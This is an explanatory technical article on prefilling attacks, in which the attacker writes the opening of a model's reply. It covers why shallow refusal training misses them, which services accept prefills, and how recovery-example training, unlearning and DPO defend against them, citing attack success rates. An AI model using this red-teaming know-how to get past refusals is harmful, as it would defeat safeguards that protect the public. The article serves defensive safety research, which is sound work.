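# Training language models to resist prefilling attacks: data augmentation and attention regularisation

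## What a prefilling attack is and why refusal training misses it

A prefilling attack is a way of getting a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker leaves the request unchanged but writes the opening of the model's reply, called the prefill, and the model continues from there. The prefill is usually a few words that read as though the model had already begun to comply. The attack takes little skill and almost no computation, and years of safety training have not removed it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models that anyone can download and got harmful answers from every one.

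Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training works reasonably well when the model writes its reply from the first word. Researchers have tried to make models refuse even after a harmful prefilled opening by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, by strengthening refusal inside the network, and by reducing the model's attention to the prefilled words. These methods all change the model's weights, so the changes remain when someone else runs the model on their own computer without the developer's external filters.

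### Tokens, training and attention

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$ and the reply so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the reply and runs the model again. If $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product of these single steps:

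$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula treats the tokens $y_{<t}$ the same way whether the model produced them or somebody typed them in.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then align it by training it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect good replies $y$ to sample requests $x$ and adjust the weights to lower the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each token in those replies given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates its own replies, a scoring model that imitates human preferences rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

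The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary, it is $\sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as $P$ puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under $Q$. The KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model at one position in a reply measures how much alignment changed the prediction there.

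Attention is the step in which a language model uses information from earlier token positions to process the current one. The model scores each earlier position for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Each layer does this many times in parallel. A token that comes after a prefill can draw on both the request and the prefill, but because the weights must add up to 1, more weight on one leaves less for the other.

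### The attack, and the feature it abuses

In ordinary generation the model samples its first token from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and goes on from there. In a prefilling attack the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k$, and the model's own sampling starts at token $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k)$$

Prefilling is a decoding-stage attack because it interferes only with how the model generates its reply, leaving the weights and the request unchanged. Struppek and colleagues trace it to 2023 work by Vega and colleagues, who called it priming.

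Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing output into a format such as JSON, and keeping a model in character during role-play. The company's current technical reference, *Create a Message*, gives an example in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (", so the next token is almost certain to be a letter.

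Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can mount the attack, also called sockpuppeting, because they control the text that the model continues. Kien Do's *Sockpuppeting* (2026), a report for the security company Trend Micro, found that common software for self-hosting accepts a prefill without any check unless the administrator adds one. Users of a hosted model can mount the attack only if the provider's interface lets them supply the start of a reply.

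Anthropic's interface let customers prefill the model's reply, and as late as January 2025 the company was extending the feature to requests that use tools. It later dropped the feature model by model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.6 came out without support for prefilling on 5 February 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, and in October the company warned developers that code with prefills written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5. Models without the feature now return an error when a request ends in a partial reply. Anthropic keeps one narrow exception. If a model refuses partway through a reply, the customer may in some cases pass the partial reply to a second model, which continues it.

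Anthropic gave no reason in those entries. Safety is the obvious possibility, but another is that prefilling was already incompatible with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic noted this incompatibility in a later version of its guide, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 think on every request. This second explanation fits Opus 4.6 less well, since Anthropic only recommended thinking for that model.

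OpenAI had no prefilling feature to withdraw, but it has been plainer about its motive. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a staff member wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefilling because it "gets around some of our policy/safety training". The staff member regretted this because prefilling is so useful for writing prompts. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Ted Sanders of OpenAI urged Anthropic to disable the feature too and hoped that all the major providers would (*All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*). The reason given in reply for keeping it was that Anthropic believed its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and responses, were robust to prefills.

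Blocking prefills at the interface is the simplest defence, and it fully protects that interface, but it doesn't change the underlying model. Do found that Microsoft's Azure service accepted prefills for GPT-4o although OpenAI's own interface did not, and that Google's Vertex AI accepted them for some models but not others. In a test of 11 models, every model that received the prefill sometimes complied, from 0.5% of 420 attempts for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic still measures how its models respond to prefills, and in June 2026 it reported a minor regression from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Blocking also can't protect models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's interface.

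### Evidence that alignment is shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the influential explanation of why a few words can undo so much training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They called alignment shallow when it changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Their experiments used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small models that are long outdated, so the numbers below are historical, but the mechanism they proposed is still the starting point for the defences.

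"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful. Most refusals began with the same few words. The aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

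They then reversed the attack by prefilling base models, which had received no safety training, with a refusal. Without a prefill, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Prefilling "I apologize" lowered the rate to 14.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The longer phrase lowered base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models are trained on text that includes many refusals, and text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Training that only teaches a model how to begin its replies can therefore make it look almost perfectly safe.

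That experiment shows only that the shortcut exists. To test whether alignment relies on this shortcut in practice, Qi and colleagues generated harmful answers to the same 330 instructions, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They fed these answers token by token to the aligned models and their base models, and computed the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model would.

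Some of that decline would probably appear with any two related models, because the more of a text both have seen, the less there is left to disagree about. The more direct test is to prefill the aligned model with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and see what it does:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Harmful replies from aligned Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
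| 40 | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the rate of harmful replies was close to zero. The first five prefilled tokens caused most of the increase, and the rate barely changed after ten, as one would expect if the protection sat at the very start of the reply. But even with 40 harmful tokens in place, the model avoided a harmful reply in more than four cases out of ten, so some of its alignment extended beyond the start.

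Qi and colleagues also studied a different threat, an attacker who retrains the model. When they fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest changes in the model's predictions were again on the first few tokens. If refusal depends on so small a part of the reply, such an attacker has little to undo.

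### Why ordinary training stops at the first tokens

The arithmetic is simple. Let $h$ be a harmful reply, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training has pushed the first factor to 0 and left the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the harmful reply by itself, and it will pass any safety test that lets it write freely. A prefill supplies $h_1$, which removes the first factor, so the model completes the harmful reply with probability 1.

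Real models are less extreme, but milder numbers give a similar result. Suppose the first harmful token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the harmful reply, once that token is there, has a probability of 0.9. A tester who samples freely will see the harmful reply about once in 1,100 tries, while an attacker who prefills that one token will get it nine times out of ten.

Supervised fine-tuning does not directly train the second factor, because its examples are refusals from the first word. If $r$ is the refusal that the model should learn, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, and every term conditions on the request and the earlier words of a refusal. No term conditions on the beginning of a harmful reply, so the model's behaviour after such a beginning depends on generalisation from other training data. Human writers are unlikely to supply the missing examples, since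 someone asked to write an example refusal would not naturally write half a step of harmful instructions and then decline.

RLHF also gives the model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening, even though the model explores different replies and the scoring model penalises harmful ones wherever they occur. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal on harmful requests, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for how it continues one. Qi and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in the optimisation, because the better the model gets at refusing from the first word, the less training it receives for any other situation. To supply the missing cases, they constructed recovery examples, which join the start of a harmful reply to a refusal.

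Prefilling is the most direct way past the first tokens, but other attacks also get past them. One varies the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and draws many replies until one does not refuse. On aligned Llama-2-7B, this succeeded for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Someone who runs the model can also alter the token probabilities before each draw to make a refusal less likely to begin. Adversarial suffixes change the request instead, but they also target the first tokens of the reply. An optimiser searches for a string of tokens that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the request, which gives the attacker the effect of a prefill without being able to edit the reply.

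### Open-weight models in 2026

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI carried out the largest survey of prefilling attacks so far. They tested 50 models from six providers, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main results count an attack as successful only if two automated judges both rated the reply substantially helpful for the harmful purpose.

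On five of six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. An attacker who could try every kind succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all the models. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where trying every kind still succeeded on 75% of requests.

These rules favour the attacker, who gets up to 115 attempts at each request and needs only one to work. Do's much lower figures count every attempt separately and cover different kinds of request, so they do not conflict with these results. For a fair comparison, Struppek and colleagues also ran the same number of attempts without a prefill. Most of the six large models held up fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Its alignment was already weak, so prefilling adds little.

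Within most model families, the attacks succeeded about as often on large models as on small ones, though among the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models the larger ones were easier to attack. The shallow alignment account would predict that size matters little, since a larger model trained on the same kind of examples has the same gap in its training.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their answer, which may protect them by giving them time to notice that something is wrong. The survey gives this some support. Prefills placed in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning had a combined success rate of only 25%, compared with 99% or more when the prefill was in the final answer with no reasoning before it. Several other reasoning models wrote out the harmful material while reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted these as successes, since whoever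 runs the model can read both parts. Prefills that imitated a particular model's own way of reasoning worked better still. On the Qwen3-Next reasoning model, such a prefill raised the success rate from about 32%, for the best general kind, to 55%, and a further adjustment raised it to 84%.

A generic phrase of agreement, the textbook example of the attack, worked on about a fifth of requests on average across the six large models, while the most effective kind of prefill worked on nearly three quarters. A developer who tests a model against the textbook example alone could easily conclude that the model resists prefilling attacks when it doesn't.

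The survey used language models as judges, and a manual check found some errors in both directions, though not enough to change the overall trends. Nobody verified that the harmful answers were correct. The requests were also fairly general, and results might differ for highly technical ones, particularly where the attack interferes with reasoning. For example, with its reasoning stage empty, GPT-OSS-120B lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark under almost every kind of prefill.

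Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses. When Struppek and colleagues ran three abliterated models on the same requests, with five attempts each and no prefill, success rates were between 78% and 98%, roughly what an attacker with every kind of prefill achieved on the original models. Training a model to resist prefills therefore blocks an easy attack that needs no change to the weights and also works through any hosted service that accepts a prefill, but it does not make open weights safe against someone willing to modify them.

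## Training on replies that recover from a harmful opening

In a recovery example, the reply begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal, a case that ordinary refusal training leaves out. Qi and colleagues built such examples partly as a defence and partly to test their explanation of why prefilling works, which is that training does not affect what the model writes after a harmful opening. If they are right, a modest amount of training on such openings should remove most of the vulnerability.

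### How the training works

Each safety example is a triplet $(x, h, r)$ of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from red-teaming data, which people write to provoke bad behaviour from a model. They made sure that none appeared in the test sets. They generated the refusals with the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful replies with a copy of it that they had fine-tuned until it stopped refusing.

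Ordinary refusal training raises $\pi(r \mid x)$, the probability of the refusal $r$ given the request $x$. Recovery training cuts the harmful reply off after its first $k$ tokens, written $h_{\le k}$, and raises $\pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$. The resulting text reads oddly because the harmful reply breaks off, often in the middle of a sentence, and the refusal follows without any transition.

The harmful tokens serve only as context. The loss excludes them, so training never rewards the model for writing them. No separate term penalises the harmful continuation, but raising the probability of a refusal leaves less for other continuations, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Suppose that after some harmful opening the model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.9 and the first word of a refusal 0.001. If training raises the refusal word to 0.95, the harmful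 token can have a probability of at most 0.05.

The earlier split of a harmful reply's probability after its first token works at any cut-off:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Recovery examples lower the second factor, which a prefill leaves in place, for every $k$ in the training range.

The full training objective has a safety part and a benign part:

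$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r) \sim D_H,\; k \sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, $D_H$ for the triplets, $P_k$ for the distribution of cut-offs, and $D_B$ for a set of harmless requests $x'$ with replies $y'$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 0.2, so safety data make up a fifth of the total.

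The harmless requests come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat itself generated the replies before the new training began, so the benign part of the loss trains the model to keep answering as it did before. Without this part, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything.

The cut-off is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal from the first word. Otherwise, it is a whole number chosen uniformly at random from 1 to 100. Keeping so many ordinary refusals presumably stops the model from learning to refuse only after it has started to comply.

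Qi and colleagues implemented the weight of 0.2 by putting 16 safety examples and 64 benign ones in each training batch. They ran ten passes over the 256 triplets, with 16 batches per pass, for about 160 updates to the model. About 8 of the 80 examples in a batch contained a harmful opening. The whole run therefore included roughly 1,280 such examples, about five from each triplet, with the opening cut off at different points.

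This is very little training, and it includes few examples of each opening length. Only about 1 in 20 of those openings, or about 64 examples, were five tokens or shorter.

### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

For the prefilling test, Qi and colleagues reused the HEx-PHI instructions and the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers from their earlier experiment. GPT-4 Turbo scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. They also tested two other attacks, optimised suffixes and altered sampling settings, each on HEx-PHI and on the requests its inventors had used. All figures are averages over three runs.

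| Attack | Test set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
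| Altered sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

With five tokens prefilled, the attack worked on about 139 of the 330 instructions before this training and about 9 after it. The model had seen few openings that short, the test requests were new to it, and a different model had written the harmful text. So it had learned to break off harmful replies in general, at whatever point it had reached, and had not just memorised particular texts.

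The training appeared to reduce general usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Optimised suffixes remained much more effective than prefills. One likely reason is that Qi and colleagues searched for a new suffix against each model they tested. They ran the search ten times and reported the three most successful runs, so the figures are close to the worst case. But they fixed the prefills in advance and did not look for the ones that the retrained model handled worst.

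The prefilling figures are rather favourable to the defence because the test used openings of harmful answers as prefills, as the training did. The test did not include the kinds of prefill that worked best in the later survey by Struppek and colleagues. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that attacks designed specifically against the defence might get past it.

They also reported that the KL divergence between the retrained model and the base model was now much higher over the later tokens of a harmful answer, and they took this as a sign that alignment had become deeper. The increase confirms that training changed the model's predictions at those positions, but it is weak evidence of anything more. Training rewarded the model for putting most of its probability on "I cannot" after every harmful token, and a model that does this will differ greatly from the base model at every position.

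### What happens when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards

Qi and colleagues also tested recovery training against attackers who can retrain the model, although it was not designed to stop them. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI instructions that got a harmful answer, without any prefill, after further fine-tuning on various datasets.

| Data for the later fine-tuning | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
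|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training protects poorly against fine-tuning on harmful data, after which the model still gave harmful answers to more than half the instructions. It seems to protect well when the data is harmless. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as summarising, can accidentally weaken its refusals, and recovery training removed most of that damage.

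Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar result. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a general set of instructions and measured its harmfulness on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. The score was 21.4% for the original model and 4.4% for one with recovery training.

These tests omit the most important case here, where someone fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose and an attacker then prefills its reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* with a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. With 100 harmful tokens prefilled, the model refused about 90% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and about 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

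The two findings fit together if ordinary refusal and recovery are partly separate habits. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still refuses from the first word, so a test without a prefill shows little harm, but it has mostly lost the ability to stop in the middle of a reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because ordinary instruction data reward the model for continuing a reply smoothly, while recovery examples reward it for breaking off abruptly, so more ordinary data works against the defence. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because people routinely fine-tune them with no bad intentions.

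To defend against attackers who fine-tune the model, Qi and colleagues used a separate method, a fine-tuning loss that limits how far the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply can move. On the original Llama model, this loss lowered the attack success rate after training on 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. Applying it to the recovery-trained model gave 5.2%, and across the different attacks the combination was not consistently better than the loss alone. The method only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, since an attacker with the weights would use the normal loss.

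### Newer models and other judges

The original experiment used one model, from 2023. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on two newer models as a baseline for their own method. With prefills of 3 to 25 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 54.7% to 7.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 34.6% to 1.0% on Gemma-2-2B. They tested on a held-out part of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but their training data included other parts of it, so the test was probably somewhat easier than the original one. For most of the methods they compared, most of the gain in robustness came in the first of ten passes over the data.

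Bach and colleagues confirmed the result on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, where recovery training lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks on AdvBench from 23.0% to 0.8%. The effect on prefilling has therefore appeared in more than one laboratory and more than one model, although all of these models are small and none is recent.

Bach and colleagues also have a different explanation of why alignment is shallow. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's weights, and they argue that this gradient is strongest for the first tokens of a reply and weakens for later ones. Early tokens influence every token after them, so the weights that govern them are adjusted by many terms of the loss, whereas a late token affects little beyond its own term. On this view, safety training starts to change the model's behaviour at later positions but never finishes.

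Recovery training changes the model's behaviour in about 160 updates, using the ordinary loss and placing the refusal as late as the 101st token. If late positions were hard to train, this should not be enough. The lack of recovery examples in the usual data therefore explains the result better than weaker gradients at late positions do, though weaker gradients may still play some part.

The choice of judge matters more for this defence than for most. Qi and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it received the top score of 5, so a 4 counted as safe. They applied the same rule to both models, but recovery training produces replies that give some harmful detail and then stop, and these might score just below 5. Part of the measured improvement could come from replies that moved from 5 to 4.

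Yuan and colleagues, who independently came up with training on harmful openings at about the same time, checked for something like this in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024). In one test, human judges counted a reply as unsafe if it contained any harmful step, even if a refusal followed. The success rates hardly changed, because the model almost always refused before giving any harmful step. That model had further training besides recovery examples, so the result eases the worry about the original experiment but doesn't settle it.

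### Longer prefills than the training covered

Qi and colleagues trained with harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested with at most 40. Even within the trained range, the attack success rate rose with length, from 2.8% to 4.5%. An attacker could also use openings longer than 100 tokens, which these tests did not cover.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it answered every harmful request, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the first 500 tokens of such answers and looked for words of refusal in the next 50.

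| Test set | Refusals, original Gemma-2-9B | Refusals, recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure further into the reply, so attackers and defenders end up competing over length. Their results support a milder conclusion, that the protection weakens with length but partly carries over to openings longer than any in training. The trained model refused about 90% of the time at 100 tokens. At five times the longest opening in training, it still refused about half the time, while the original model almost never did, so an attacker using an opening that long has roughly even odds of success.

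The table reports refusal rates, so attack success rates can't be found by subtracting them from 100%. A reply that drifts into something harmless without refusing counts as a failure, as does one that refuses only after 60 tokens. The true rate of harmful answers is therefore probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

One remedy is to train with longer openings. Yuan and colleagues did this by cutting off each harmful reply at a random point, but they did not test long prefills. Results from models that reason before answering suggest that length remains a problem. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on harmful prefills with the RECAP method had a safety score of 72.4 when 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning were prefilled, but 40.7 when all of the unsafe reasoning was prefilled.

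### Attacks that disguise the request

"Deep" in this literature refers to position in the reply. Qi and colleagues noted that safety could be deep or shallow in other ways, and several later tests show that a model can recover well from prefills yet remain weak elsewhere.

The clearest evidence comes from the experiments of Yuan and colleagues on Llama-3-70B, in which they added harmful openings to otherwise standard safety training and changed nothing else. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports these success rates:

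| Attack | Standard safety training | With harmful openings added |
|---|---|---|
| Request rewritten as a text to complete | 95.0% | 25.0% |
| AutoDAN (automatic search for a readable prompt) | 74.0% | 36.0% |
| Request in a made-up cipher | 51.5% | 21.5% |
| Known jailbreak prompt from the internet | 41.0% | 35.5% |
| PAIR (a second model keeps rephrasing the request) | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Request hidden in a programming task | 86.0% | 88.0% |

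The biggest gain is on the attack that most resembles prefilling, where the model continues a text instead of answering a user. Attacks that rephrased the request or hid it in code worked as well as before. Yuan and colleagues think code is too unlike the training data for the model to recognise when to stop. This seems right, and the limit probably extends beyond code, because the model can break off a harmful reply only if it recognises the harm, and recovery examples always pair an openly harmful request with an openly harmful answer.

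Zhao and colleagues found that recovery training also did little against attacks that start with innocent questions and work towards a harmful one over several turns. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 51.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 55.4% to 50.5% on Gemma-2-2B. They suggest the cause may be a lack of long conversations in the training data.

The studies disagree on how much recovery training helps against optimised suffixes and AutoDAN. Bach and colleagues measured a fall in the success rate of suffix attacks from 51.0% to 1.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the rate on the original model varied so much (a standard deviation of 42.9 points) that the size of the gain is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that suffix attacks' success rate fell from 30.7% to 14.3% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 19.0% to 15.6% on Gemma-2-2B. AutoDAN's success rate halved in the experiments on Llama-3-70B, but Zhang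 and colleagues found no benefit on Gemma-2-9B, where AutoDAN succeeded 92% of the time against the original model and 94% against the recovery-trained one. Recovery training often helps against attacks that aim for a compliant opening, but how much depends on the model, so it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

### Recovery examples as a patch or as part of alignment

Meta has not published the data and procedure it used to align Llama 2. Qi and colleagues therefore added recovery examples to a model that had already learned shallow refusal, which they called inherently sub-optimal. A model trained on recovery examples throughout its alignment might learn the behaviour more thoroughly or lose it less easily.

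Yuan and colleagues started earlier, with base models of the Llama 3 and Mistral families, and taught helpfulness and safety together using 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests. The models therefore never had a stage in which they learned only to refuse from the first word. The mixed results on Llama-3-70B come from this set-up, so starting earlier does not by itself help against disguised requests. Including harmful openings in the data did raise the share of refusals that came after the start of the reply, from about 20% with standard safety training to at least half. However, the study used only supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that commercial developers add, and none of its six main attacks was a plain prefill of the model's reply.

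Developers do not seem to have solved the problem in their own alignment training. In their survey of open-weight models, Struppek and colleagues saw meaningful progress in GPT-OSS and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, but concluded that recent advances in alignment had not adequately addressed prefilling.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) intervened from the start of training. One of them, Kaifeng Lyu, also worked on the original recovery experiment. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. After every passage of up to about 100 words, they inserted a short verdict on whether the passage was safe, and an unsafe verdict ended the text. They used the same format in fine-tuning. This teaches the model to check what it has just written at regular intervals, whereas a recovery example teaches it to switch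 straight to a refusal.

They tested these models with harmful prefills from the same HEx-PHI answers and used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The models with regular verdicts complied less often than both a conventionally trained model and one whose makers had filtered and rewritten unsafe text before training.

In the same study, Li and colleagues also trained models on the verdicts only during fine-tuning. These models stopped checking themselves under attack more often than models trained on the verdicts from the start, and they misjudged more unsafe text as safe. When an attacker fine-tuned them on harmful examples, they quickly stopped checking, while the models trained from the start kept checking for longer. If the same is true of recovery examples, experiments that add them to a finished model understate how well they could work, but nobody has yet tested this.

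Even training from the start did not make the behaviour permanent. For the results to last, the company running the model had to mix a few examples from the original fine-tuning data, verdicts included, into any later fine-tuning and add a marker to the prompt that triggers the check. Without those two measures, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to take either measure.

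## Later ways of training on harmful openings

The original recovery training raises the probability of a prepared refusal after a harmful opening. It lowers the probability of the harmful continuation only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely. It also gives every word of the refusal equal weight, although a few words determine whether the reply switches to a refusal. Some later methods change the loss to address both weaknesses. Others apply the idea to models that reason before they answer, or move part of the training into pretraining.

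### Unlearning the harmful reply

Zhao and colleagues, who repeated the original method as a baseline, proposed dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR). It keeps the recovery loss and adds a term that makes the harmful reply itself less likely. For a request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta \log \rho_h), \qquad \rho_h = \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}$$

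The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the training, so $\rho_h$ measures how far training has changed the probability of the harmful reply. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, here 0.5, controls how quickly the second term's effect fades.

That term comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making models forget. A cruder method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of harmful text without limit, and Zhao and colleagues found that it badly damaged the models' general abilities. NPO's effect on the model weakens as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The effect is proportional to $\rho_h^\beta/(1+\rho_h^\beta)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the harmful reply has become 10,000 times less likely, this factor is about 0.01 and the term barely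 changes the model.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 400 harmful requests (180 from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI) and 400 ordinary Alpaca examples to preserve usefulness. They generated the refusals and harmful replies in the same way as Qi and colleagues. The table shows how often prefills of 3 to 25 tokens succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. W-DOOR is a weighted version of the method, and DPO is the standard alternative.

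| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Recovery examples with the ordinary loss | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement. Unlearning adds 1.6 percentage points on Llama and almost nothing on Gemma, where there was little left to gain. It helps more against optimised suffixes, lowering their success rate from 14.3% to 9.3% on Llama and from 15.6% to 10.6% on Gemma, compared with recovery examples alone. However, Zhao and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the original models and reused them on all the others, so an attacker who targeted the defended model directly would probably do better.

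### Why preference optimisation resists prefills less well

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of aligning models, and Meta used it for Llama 3, so its weak result matters. It learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. With the refusal as the preferred reply, and $\rho_r$ defined in the same way as $\rho_h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_r - \beta \log \rho_h)$$

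Only the gap between the two ratios counts. The model can widen it by making the refusal more likely, but also by making the harmful reply less likely and leaving the refusal where it was. The gradient shows what happens then:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \, \frac{\rho_h^\beta}{\rho_r^\beta + \rho_h^\beta} \, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)\big]$$

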